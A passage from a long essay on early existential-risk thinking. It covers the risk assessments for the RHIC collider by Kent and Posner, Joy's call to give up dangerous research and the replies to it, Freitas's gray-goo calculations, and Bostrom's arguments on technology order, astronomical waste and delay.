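| Moon, counting only gold-like nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
| Stars, if strangelets destroy them quickly | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| Stars, if the destruction takes billions of years | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |

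Kent's figures, including the 120 expected deaths from RHIC, are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. He argued that a limit is reassuring on its own only if we would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that large. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. On the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, a 2 × 10^−8 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Álvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

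The multiplication is sound, and both teams had made simpler mistakes. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their limit, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that period is one, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 percent

The lunar limits have the same weakness. If the risk were exactly at the limit, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. For 95 percent confidence, the limits would have to be about three times higher.

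After Kent complained, the Brookhaven physicists removed their reassuring remarks about the limits and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version of their paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

For an acceptable level, he turned to British rules on radioactive waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk until the chance of serious harm to a small group, which might kill about five people, was below one in a million per year. The equivalent risk of killing everyone is a billion times smaller:

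10^−6 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−15 per year

So far Kent had given no weight to future generations, so even someone who agreed with Narveson that nobody loses by never being born could accept the calculation. He then supposed that ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each living 100 years. Extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, ten million times as many as the catastrophe would kill directly, and the acceptable risk would fall to 10^−22 per year. He left out space settlement and longer lifespans. He admitted that counting these lives was controversial, and asked who would lose by their absence.

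Some physicists at Brookhaven and CERN, the European laboratory where Dar and his colleagues worked, discussed a looser standard, under which an artificial risk might be acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from asteroids, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent replied that we do not excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year just because many more die of natural causes.

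Kent's own standard may be impossible to meet. Even in careful work, the chance of an undiscovered error in the physics or the arithmetic is surely greater than 10^−15. In 2015 Kent found that he had mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven limits. The further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments he recommended could reduce the uncertainty, but not by enough to meet the standard. His more practical proposal was to agree on acceptable limits before anyone had built an expensive machine, and to involve experts who had no stake in it.

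RHIC started in 2000. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), on a more powerful collider at CERN, found that RHIC's results had strengthened the case against strangelets. The physicists seem to have been right about strangelets, but this does not show that their first account of the risk was a good basis for approving the collider.

### Posner's valuation of the collider

The judge Richard Posner made RHIC one of his main examples in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He wanted governments to apply cost-benefit analysis to disasters that might end civilization or kill everyone, even when their probabilities were little more than guesses. *The Big One*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (Parson 2007), sets out Posner's calculation for the collider.

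Posner valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the six billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born:

6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

He put the annual probability of disaster at one in ten million, which made the expected loss $60 million a year. Over ten years, with future losses discounted at 3 percent, this came to about $500 million. He supposed that RHIC's research was worth $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion over the same period, and that the collider cost $1.7 billion. The balance was therefore:

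$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion

On these figures, RHIC was worth building only if one ignored the risk to the Earth. That result depends heavily on the probability Posner used, which he chose as a value between the two teams' figures. Those figures were upper limits, not estimates. If he had used the limit of 2 × 10^−8 over ten years, the expected loss would have been about $10 million, and RHIC would have been worth building. With the limit of one in 100,000, the loss would have been about $5 billion. The Harvard Crimson gave the one-in-ten-million probability as a figure for a whole decade. On that reading, the loss would be about $50 million, and RHIC would again be worth building. Posner also suspected that the research might have no social value at all, in which case the collider would not be worth its cost even if it posed no risk to the Earth.

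His value for a life is harder to defend. Economists usually infer a few million dollars from what people pay to avoid small risks, but Posner divided this by about 100 for probabilities below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore them. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. The effect is clearest in Posner's figures for asteroids. He put the cost of a large asteroid that killed everyone at $600 trillion. For a smaller and more probable one that killed 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per life and got $3 quadrillion. Human extinction therefore costs one-fifth as much as the deaths of a quarter of humanity. Posner's method makes extinction the smaller loss only because it is less likely, whereas Sagan and Parfit had ranked it as the worse disaster.

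For the smaller asteroid, Posner calculated the probability implied by public spending. Governments spent about $4 million a year on the danger, which, divided by the $3 quadrillion loss, gives about one in 750 million. The estimated probability was much higher, at one in 250,000, so he concluded that governments were spending too little. As Parson points out, this comparison ignores how much protection more money would buy. If nothing could prevent a disaster, spending on prevention would make no sense, however large the loss.

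### What Posner thought law and science lacked

Posner thought that judges and lawyers knew too little science to deal with such cases. He wanted law schools to train a "nontrivial number" (quoted by Kapusta) of lawyers who were comfortable with scientific methods. He also thought that scientists lacked independence when they judged their own experiments, and The Harvard Crimson quotes him as writing that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists". He noted that the four members of Marburger's committee had strong reasons to want RHIC to go ahead.

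He asked Congress to consider a federal board that would review research in areas such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also cited a proposal by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero, a former secretary-general of the Pugwash conferences. Calogero wanted Brookhaven to employ one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try as hard as it could to prove the experiments dangerous.

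Kapusta, a physicist who had joined an experiment at CERN's new collider, defended the committee. He said that, to his knowledge, its two theorists had not written a paper together before the report, and its two experimentalists had not worked in the same collaboration. He added that physicists enjoy finding faults in one another's work, but he conceded that a lawyer could reasonably prefer two opposing sides. The report's history supports Posner, because the committee withdrew its reassurances only after an outsider objected. A second team might have raised the same objections before the government approved the experiments.

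### Rees's even odds

Rees, who had helped to devise the cosmic-ray argument about vacuum decay, discussed colliders in *Our Final Century* (2003) but was much more worried about biotechnology. A nuclear weapon requires materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for, but he expected that a few people with ordinary laboratory equipment would be able to make a dangerous virus. He offered to bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single act of bioterrorism or a biological accident would have killed a million people. Covid-19 had killed more than a million by the end of that year, so the outcome depends on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which is still disputed.

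The book also covered nuclear war, asteroids, climate change, runaway nanotechnology and machines that surpass people. Rees thought the odds were no better than even that our present civilization would survive to the end of the century. This was a personal judgement, since he did not derive it from separate probabilities for each danger. He later said he had in mind a severe setback.

He thought no experiment with even a remote chance of destroying the world should go ahead unless the public, or a representative group, was satisfied that the risk was acceptable. He took seriously the idea that scientists should hold back from some research, as biologists did in the 1970s when they paused certain experiments on genes. But he doubted that a worldwide ban could be enforced, even if every scientific academy supported it, and expected it to slow the work at best.

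Rees thought that life from Earth might spread through space and evolve far beyond humans, and that small settlements away from Earth would protect the species. But his estimate for the century and his proposals for science did not depend on these hopes for the distant future.

### Why the early estimates cannot be averaged

The average of Leslie's 30 percent, Bostrom's minimum of 25 percent and Rees's 50 percent is 35 percent, but it is not the probability of anything, because the three men were estimating different events:

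| Possible event | Leslie: extinction within five centuries | Bostrom: existential disaster, no stated period | Rees: civilization fails by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War ruins civilization in 2060, and it recovers by 2300 | No | No | Yes |
| A virus kills everyone in 2080 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A virus kills everyone in 2400 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world government ends progress forever in 2400 | No | Yes | No |

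One might try to put the estimates on the same timescale. If the danger of extinction were constant, Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries would correspond to about 7 percent per century:

1 − 0.7^(1/5) ≈ 0.07

But Leslie had no reason to think the danger was constant, and he worried a good deal about the near future. Even if we accept the 7 percent, it is compatible with Rees's 50 percent, since most disasters that ruin a civilization would leave survivors. Bostrom's figure is only a minimum, so it could fit almost any higher estimate of the same event.

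The estimates are not independent evidence either. Bostrom had read Leslie's book closely, and Rees discussed Leslie's doomsday argument in his own. If all three made the same mistake about, say, engineered viruses, an average of their estimates would include it three times.

### Judging one experiment and comparing many dangers

Bostrom's maxipok rule would have been little help to Marburger as a laboratory director. It implies that a collider should not run if it makes existential disaster more likely overall, but it does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who should check it. Kent and Posner addressed these questions. Kent could also appeal to standards that governments already applied to radioactive waste, so an official could use his argument without any theory of human potential.

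Kent judged each hazard separately, so his method was poorly suited to deciding which one deserved attention first. If the total risk of existential disaster were 25 percent, Bostrom's tentative minimum, a nuclear weapons policy that lowered it to 24 percent would be worth 500,000 times as much as removing a risk of 2 × 10^−8 from RHIC. Bostrom's approach makes this comparison natural, and on his figures a philanthropist choosing between the two should have funded work on nuclear weapons. Kent could fairly answer that a larger danger elsewhere does not entitle a laboratory to impose a smaller one on people who have not agreed to it.

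The regulatory approach also favoured dangers that someone could quantify. Posner concentrated on asteroids, colliders, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson, Posner set aside self-copying machines and superintelligence because he thought they needed decades of scientific progress, although Bostrom had ranked both among the most likely causes of extinction. No evidence comparable to the Moon's long survival existed for technologies that nobody had built, so a regulator who waited for such evidence would have had nothing to say about them.

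Kent counted deaths and Sagan counted lost lives, so both measures also leave out a permanent tyranny in which people live comfortably. Posner's proposed board would have had the power to forbid research, and a worldwide body with the same power could in principle halt some technologies permanently. That might be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's terms, but it would not count as one under the board's test, which was whether something put human survival at risk.

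## Whether to stop, slow or reorder dangerous technology

Posner wanted a board that could forbid individual experiments. Four years earlier, in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), Joy had gone much further and proposed that researchers give up whole lines of work that were too dangerous, which he called relinquishment. His article started the main practical argument of the period. Most technologists who answered him accepted that the dangers were real but doubted that anyone could stop the technology. Bostrom then asked which technologies should arrive first and how much humanity would lose by waiting.

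### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of machines. He made his case in October 1999 in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that a personal computer would match the human brain by about 2020, had drawn Joy's attention to the subject.

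Joy expected computers to go on improving at their usual rate for another thirty years. At one doubling every 18 months, that is 20 doublings:

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

In 2000, Bill Joy thought that by 2030 people might build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, and that this could lead to intelligent robots that made improved copies of themselves. He also expected the breakthrough needed to build Drexler's molecular assemblers within about 20 years, which turned out to be too early.

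Joy worried more about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics than about nuclear weapons, because the products of these technologies might copy themselves. A single engineered microbe can become billions, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, but Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes Joy as saying of the newer technologies, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." If only one person in a hundred million would release a doomsday virus, there are 60 such people in a world of six billion, and deterrence works poorly against people who want to die with everyone else.

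Joy thought it best to stop before anyone had the weapons. The Pugwash conferences on arms control had started about 15 years too late, in his view, and an arms race is very hard to end once it begins. In 2000 no army depended on assemblers and no company sold them, so giving them up would never be easier. He also had precedents in the United States' 1969 decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and in the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that most governments had signed since.

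But one of his arguments for the danger also counts against his remedy. "Ideas can't be put back in a box", he wrote, because anyone can copy them and nobody has to mine or refine them. That would help a weapon spread, but it would also make a ban on the knowledge behind it hard to enforce.

### Whether a ban could hold

The Extropians were hostile to Joy's article. One subscriber to their mailing list predicted in March 2000 that many members would reject it because Joy thought people could and should prevent the end of humanity. In the press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) called relinquishment unethical and said it would not help us survive. Yudkowsky told the list in February 2001 that Joy's threats were more or less real but that his remedies were unworkable, the product of a "permanent state of future shock".

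Kurzweil (2000), replying to Joy in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought such machines were impossible. But he objected to giving up a field as broad as nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller. He argued that nobody could tell people with cancer that their treatments were cancelled because terrorists might misuse the same methods. If governments tried to stop the research anyway, he thought, it would continue underground, and only the least responsible people would have the most dangerous skills.

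The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, written by participants in a workshop the institute organized, granted that a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

The strength of this argument depends on who the evaders are. If 10,000 researchers would otherwise have worked on assemblers, 0.01 percent of them is one person, who is unlikely to build one alone. The argument is much stronger if the evader is a government that recruits its own team in secret. After signing the treaty against biological weapons in 1972, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Joy could answer that the treaty still made such work shameful and rare. The workshop's participants themselves thought that moral repugnance might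 have limited the use of biological weapons, which are fairly easy to make.

Some of the historical arguments against Joy were weaker. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that German missiles hit London, and British ones did not hit Germany, because of a British act of 1875 against private experiments with explosives and rockets. But the act did not stop the British government from developing missiles itself, and the government had almost seventy years to do so before the first German missile landed. A country can also recover from falling behind in rockets, whereas Joy was worried about human extinction.

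Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses has a similar weakness. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers, thanks to defences that programmers improved after each attack. Bostrom considered this kind of trial and error useless against extinction. Kurzweil expected people to respond far more vigorously to replicators that could kill, but they would need to do so before the first attack.

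### Freitas on how fast replicators could spread

Joy's critics often said that defences needed research. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle answered Joy at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000. He argued that people should find out whether nanotechnology would favour attackers or defenders before acting hastily. Later that month Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to supply some of the numbers needed to answer that question.

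Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly gray goo could consume the biosphere. He assumed that the smallest possible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. The world's living matter contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of such machines. Starting from one:

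1.2 × 10^15 kg ÷ 1.7 × 10^−18 kg ≈ 7 × 10^32 ≈ 2^109

109 doublings × 100 seconds ≈ 10,900 seconds, or about three hours

Real replicators would be slower. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single release point, though an attacker who started at a million points could reduce that to 40 minutes. Heat is a stricter limit, because building each kilogram of new machinery would release about 100 million joules. Fast replicators would create hot spots that satellites could detect immediately. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would take about 20 months to finish, which he thought was plenty of time to stop them.

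An intelligent attacker might not give 20 months' warning. Freitas thought an attacker's best strategy was to have the machines multiply in hiding, then stop copying themselves and destroy everything at once. He thought defenders had important advantages during the hidden phase, since wrecking a complicated machine takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction began, defenders could be fully protected only by preparing beforehand.

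Preparation on this scale is difficult to imagine. Freitas estimated that living things other than bacteria contain about 3 × 10^26 cells. If a tiny robot needs 100 seconds to inspect a cell and every cell gets one inspection a year, then:

3 × 10^26 cells × 100 seconds ÷ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds per year ≈ 10^21 robots

They would fill a cube ten metres on each side if packed together. Freitas described a fleet of robots to counter replicators in the air. The robots would take off from a million sites, with 88 kilograms of them at each, stretch a fine net around the Earth and sweep the atmosphere in about a day.

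Joy answered that any such shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas had reduced this danger by preferring defensive robots that could not copy themselves, so a faulty one could not multiply. But the owners would still have robots inside every plant, animal and person, and the factories that made them could presumably make weapons too. The calculation shows that physics doesn't rule out a defence, but it is a political question whether the defenders would have it in time. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo* on the Extropians' list, thanked Freitas for the hard numbers but said he had several concerns.

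### A narrow ban that both sides could accept

Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that could forage and copy themselves in nature, but he would have allowed computer simulations of them to continue. He recommended infrared satellites to watch for hot spots and a long research programme on countermeasures.

The Foresight group had reached a similar position before Joy's article. Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, Reynolds and others drafted the first guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Under these guidelines, an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Engineers should make it depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in the wild, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They should also encrypt its stored blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, which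 prevents the machine from evolving.

In May 2000, shortly after his article appeared, Joy accepted an invitation to discuss the draft and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the laboratory. Following the published version was still voluntary, and its drafters as a group endorsed no treaty. They pointed to biologists, who had continued to submit privately funded experiments for review under the US rules on recombinant DNA though they were not required to.

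The objection about the 0.01 percent applies to these rules too, since someone willing to break a worldwide ban would also ignore a voluntary code. The guidelines could prevent accidents by careful engineers, but they did much less to prevent deliberate misuse, which Drexler and Bostrom both considered the larger danger.

The advantage of the Foresight Institute's guidelines over Joy's proposal is that developers would give up little by following them if, as Drexler and Phoenix argued, molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming replicators. The 2004 revision described manufacturing machines that would be as inert outside their factory as a light bulb out of its socket. Freitas and Merkle compared nanotechnology to explosives, which societies regulate according to risk, from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons.

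Joy and his critics disagreed more about how much to forbid than about whether to forbid anything. By late 2003 Joy was saying that these technologies would not stop on their own and that people should "give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle, who wanted to build nanotechnology, presented this as a concession. Meanwhile, Joy's original proposal had found other supporters. Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades, and that one of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Officials at the U.S. House of Representatives cited the essay in the background paper for a hearing on nanotechnology in April 2003.

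### Bostrom's proposal to change the order

In 2002, Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that a ban on any feasible technology with large commercial potential would probably fail. He added that the harm from a few violations depends on the technology. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is good enough because a few illegal factories do limited harm, but a single illegal replicator might kill everyone.

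Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He called his policy differential technological development, which meant delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For biology, this meant doing more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. For nanotechnology, it meant putting a shield in place before many countries or groups could build replicators.

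A simple model shows why the order can matter more than the pace. Suppose that once replicators are possible, there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone releases them until a shield exists:

shield arrives 20 years later: 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent

shield arrives 5 years later: 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10 percent

If a ban on the entire field delayed both the replicators and the shield by thirty years, the gap between them would stay the same, and so would the risk. Joy's best answer is that thirty years might give governments time to build better institutions, which could lower the 2 percent.

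The policy requires someone to know in advance which research is protective. The Australian scientists who made a lethal mousepox virus had been working on pest control, and vaccine developers often have to study the germs they want to protect against. Bostrom also said that research which helps attack and defence equally is good if countries "we identify as responsible" do it, because it increases their lead over possible enemies. But every government identifies itself as responsible, so if each followed this advice, they would have the arms race that both he and Joy feared.

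Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the arrival of nanotechnological replicators and the development of shields against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one main exception, for people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

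Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of existential disaster and superintelligence 20 percent, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the risk from nanotechnology:

nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28 percent

superintelligence first: 20 percent

Superintelligence first is clearly better on these figures, but they depend on it being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If developing nanotechnology first gave researchers extra time to learn how to control superintelligence, and this cut its risk to 10 percent, the total risk for that order would fall to 19 percent, slightly below the total for superintelligence first. Bostrom didn't consider this possibility in his short discussion in 2002.

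In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as we remain vulnerable to it, so leaving that condition sooner is safer. A step risk comes from a transition itself, and more time to prepare may reduce it. Bostrom considered the arrival of superintelligence mainly a step risk. People who fully accept the 2002 argument about nanotechnology can therefore still disagree about speed, depending on how much they think preparation would achieve.

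### Surveillance and pre-emptive force

Bostrom's doubts about bans applied to a world with many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, and he was willing to change those conditions. He listed surveillance, information technology and ways of making people more intelligent among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. He thought surveillance would make regulation easier to enforce.

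In a note, Bostrom conceded that dictators could use surveillance and that greater intelligence could make criminals more capable. He preferred a two-way arrangement, proposed by the writer David Brin, in which citizens can also watch the agencies that watch them. This condition matters because equipment installed to catch people who build replicators would also help the permanent world tyranny he feared, and nobody can be sure that later rulers would respect the arrangement.

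Bostrom also wanted states to be ready to use force. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler. Plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, a shield against them is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon catch up because most of the research is public. Once they did, he thought, somebody would sooner or later destroy the biosphere. He argued that responsible countries should agree to limit the use of assemblers and monitor everyone until a shield was ready. They should first try to persuade countries that refused to join, then threaten them, and attack them if nothing else worked.

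Bostrom argued that a country which develops a technology capable of causing an existential catastrophe, without adequate regulation, commits an act of aggression even if it has attacked nobody, because it exposes everyone else to a risk worse than several nuclear missiles fired at random. He thought any force used to stop it should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people, who would mostly be blameless. Democracies would have to debate this in advance, he argued, because the first demonstration of the danger might be the catastrophe itself.

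If we accept the facts of the example, it is hard to say that the other countries should do nothing. But it is difficult to know that we are in such a situation. In March 2003, a year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A government that expects a pre-emptive attack also has a reason to hide its laboratories and work faster. And an attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, which Bostrom ranked second among the causes of extinction.

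Bostrom's policy resembles relinquishment more than his remarks about bans suggest. He and Joy both wanted to stop people from using a dangerous technology freely, but Bostrom would have lifted his limits once a defence was ready, and he was prepared to enforce them by war.

### What a delay costs

Any policy of caution takes time. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later instead of sooner. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed that it contains about 10^13 stars, each of which could support ten billion people:

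10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people

If each person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^23 fewer lives, or more than 10^13 fewer every second. At that rate, the loss exceeds the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's calculation in less than a minute.

The total is much higher if computers can support conscious minds. Bostrom took an estimate that the resources of one star could power 10^42 operations per second, and used his earlier figure of 10^17 for the human brain:

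10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 per mind = 10^38 minds

Bostrom's estimate amounts to 10^38 lives lost per century of delay. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had published a larger figure in 2002, at least 10^46, derived from the rate at which the universe's usable energy runs down. Bostrom thought this was unsuitable as a minimum because it assumed that people could use all that energy, and no known technology comes close to doing so.

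These numbers seem to be an argument for the greatest possible haste. A total utilitarian who brought settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, more than almost any charity could hope to save. Bostrom then pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we can affect is a matter of years or decades. Suppose that settlement would otherwise last a billion years, and that a delay of d years would raise the chance of reaching it from 75 to 76 percent. The two options are equally good when:

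0.76 × (1,000,000,000 − d) = 0.75 × 1,000,000,000

d ≈ 13 million years

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that a total utilitarian should put safety far ahead of speed. He thought many other people should agree, as long as they didn't heavily discount the future or value each life less because there were many others.

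The last calculation leaves out the number of people per star because it would affect both sides equally. Anyone choosing between speed and safety can therefore ignore the dispute over whether simulated minds are conscious. The huge totals matter only when someone compares space settlement with a different kind of goal, such as curing a disease. Later writers often miss this distinction. As a reference entry called *astronomical waste* notes, they usually use the phrase for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

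His result is also surprisingly favourable to Joy. A century-long moratorium would take up one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so a total utilitarian should accept it if it reduced existential risk by even slightly more than that. Bostrom's case against a general ban must depend on his doubts that it would work and on the danger that it would never end.

### Whether the future is long enough

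The calculation does depend on the billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), asked what happens if humanity survives this century and then faces a similar danger in the next, and in every century after that. If the risk is always r per century and every century is equally valuable, the expected future is (1 − r) ÷ r centuries. With a 20 percent risk, that is four centuries. Now suppose someone lowers the risk for this century alone to 19 percent:

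before: 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 centuries

after: 0.81 ÷ 0.20 = 4.05 centuries

The gain is five years of civilization, compared with the ten million years that Bostrom's reasoning implied. On this model, even eliminating the risk for a century would add only one century to the expected future, because the same danger would return in the next. The gain is larger if later centuries contain more people, but a persistently high risk still makes a billion-year future practically impossible. To have even a 1 percent chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about one in two million per century.

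Thorstad's argument is awkward for anyone who believes both that existential risk is high and that reducing it now is astronomically valuable, because they must also believe that the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the expected future would last about a million centuries, and reducing risk today by one percentage point would again be worth about a million years.

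Bostrom had reason to expect such a fall in risk, because settlements around many stars are hard to destroy at once, and a friendly superintelligence or another singleton might remove most human causes of disaster. Thorstad doubts that reasons of this kind are strong enough to support so large a drop. Distance does not protect people against vacuum decay, or against a hostile superintelligence that can follow them from star to star. Bostrom's arithmetic is correct if the danger passes, but it is based on the size of the universe, which is not evidence of whether the danger will pass.

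### Speed for the people now alive

Bostrom thought that a person-affecting utilitarian would mostly leave future people out of their calculations, because almost any large policy changes who will be born. On this view, sudden extinction would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life on average. He considered that a very large disaster, but comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

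Bostrom then supposed that some people already alive might live to enjoy the settlement of space. Anti-ageing medicine or a superintelligence might arrive within their lifetimes, and given how poor technological forecasts have been, he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of living for billions of years with far greater abilities could be worth more than an ordinary lifetime. This doesn't follow if each extra year or resource adds less value than the last. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people with much less money, but thought longer lives and greater mental powers might not lose their value so quickly.

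For someone who accepts this, delay kills. About 150,000 people died each day when Bostrom wrote:

150,000 × 365 ≈ 55 million deaths a year

55 million ÷ 6 billion ≈ 0.9 percent

If the new technology would save everyone who lived to see it, nearly one percent of existing people would die during a year's delay. Someone who counts only existing people should accept the delay only if it reduced the risk of extinction by roughly one percentage point. For a total utilitarian considering a billion-year future, a reduction of about one in a billion would be enough. The two could agree about every fact and still differ by a factor of several million over how much safety a year of waiting must provide. Kurzweil raised the same concern for people who will die if research stops when he asked about cancer patients. Joy's proposal is far easier to defend if future generations count.

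Bostrom returned to this question in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), where he again considered the interests of existing people and left out the lives that might follow. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, the condition being ageing and ordinary death. Suppose people have 40 years left without it and would have 1,000 if it went well. To maximize their expected years of life, they should accept the operation at any risk of death below 96 percent:

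(1 − 0.96) × 1,000 = 40

Patients might still do better to wait if the surgeon is learning quickly. Bostrom's models included progress in safety, and under many settings of those models he found it best to move fast until the system was nearly ready, then pause briefly, when safety work would be most productive, before deploying it fully. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The paper does not overturn his 2003 conclusion, because a total utilitarian would still accept a much longer wait for a much smaller gain in safety.

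## What later existential risk studies kept and dropped

By the end of 2003 Bostrom had defined existential risk and argued that reducing it should come first, but no university had a centre for studying it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied it from 2005 until the university closed the institute in April 2024. Jason Matheny published "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007, and in 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters by specialists on particular dangers. Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.

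Much of the money and many of the later researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. One of the movement's founders, the philosopher Toby Ord, worked at the Oxford institute and wrote the field's best-known general book, *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020). The book described the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The Future of Life Institute introduced it as "a new cornerstone text" in a podcast episode also titled *The Precipice* (2020).

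### How the definition changed

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or with a drastic and permanent loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early. In 2002 Bostrom had needed a separate paragraph to exclude such a distant ending.

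He also dropped the names he had taken from Eliot's poem. His new classes were human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He defined the last three by technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. Under permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach this point. Under flawed realization, they reach it in a way that wastes most of the opportunity. Under subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects and then lose them.

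Ordinary human beings with very advanced machines could meet the 2013 definition's standard, whereas the 2002 definition required people to become posthuman. A contented society that kept the technology of 2013 forever would still fail, so anyone who disliked the 2002 definition for this reason has the same objection to the new one.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord objected that potential is not simply present or absent. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever we care about. In his book, Ord defined it more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He divided such catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable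 dystopia, in which civilization continues in a terrible form.

### A tyranny that finally collapses

These definitions agree about a virus that kills everyone next year. They disagree about a case that Cotton-Barratt and Ord used to test them. Suppose a regime takes over the world, prevents rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for 10,000 years. Life under it is worth nothing, but there is always a slim chance of escape. If the expected value of humanity's future was 100 beforehand, and people have a 5 percent chance of regaining it, then:

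before the takeover: 100

after the takeover: 0.05 × 100 = 5

The regime could end if rebels overthrew it and restored humanity's prospects, or if a supervolcano ruined agriculture for decades and killed everyone.

| Definition | When the regime takes over | If rebels free humanity | If the eruption kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | A catastrophe, at the eruption |
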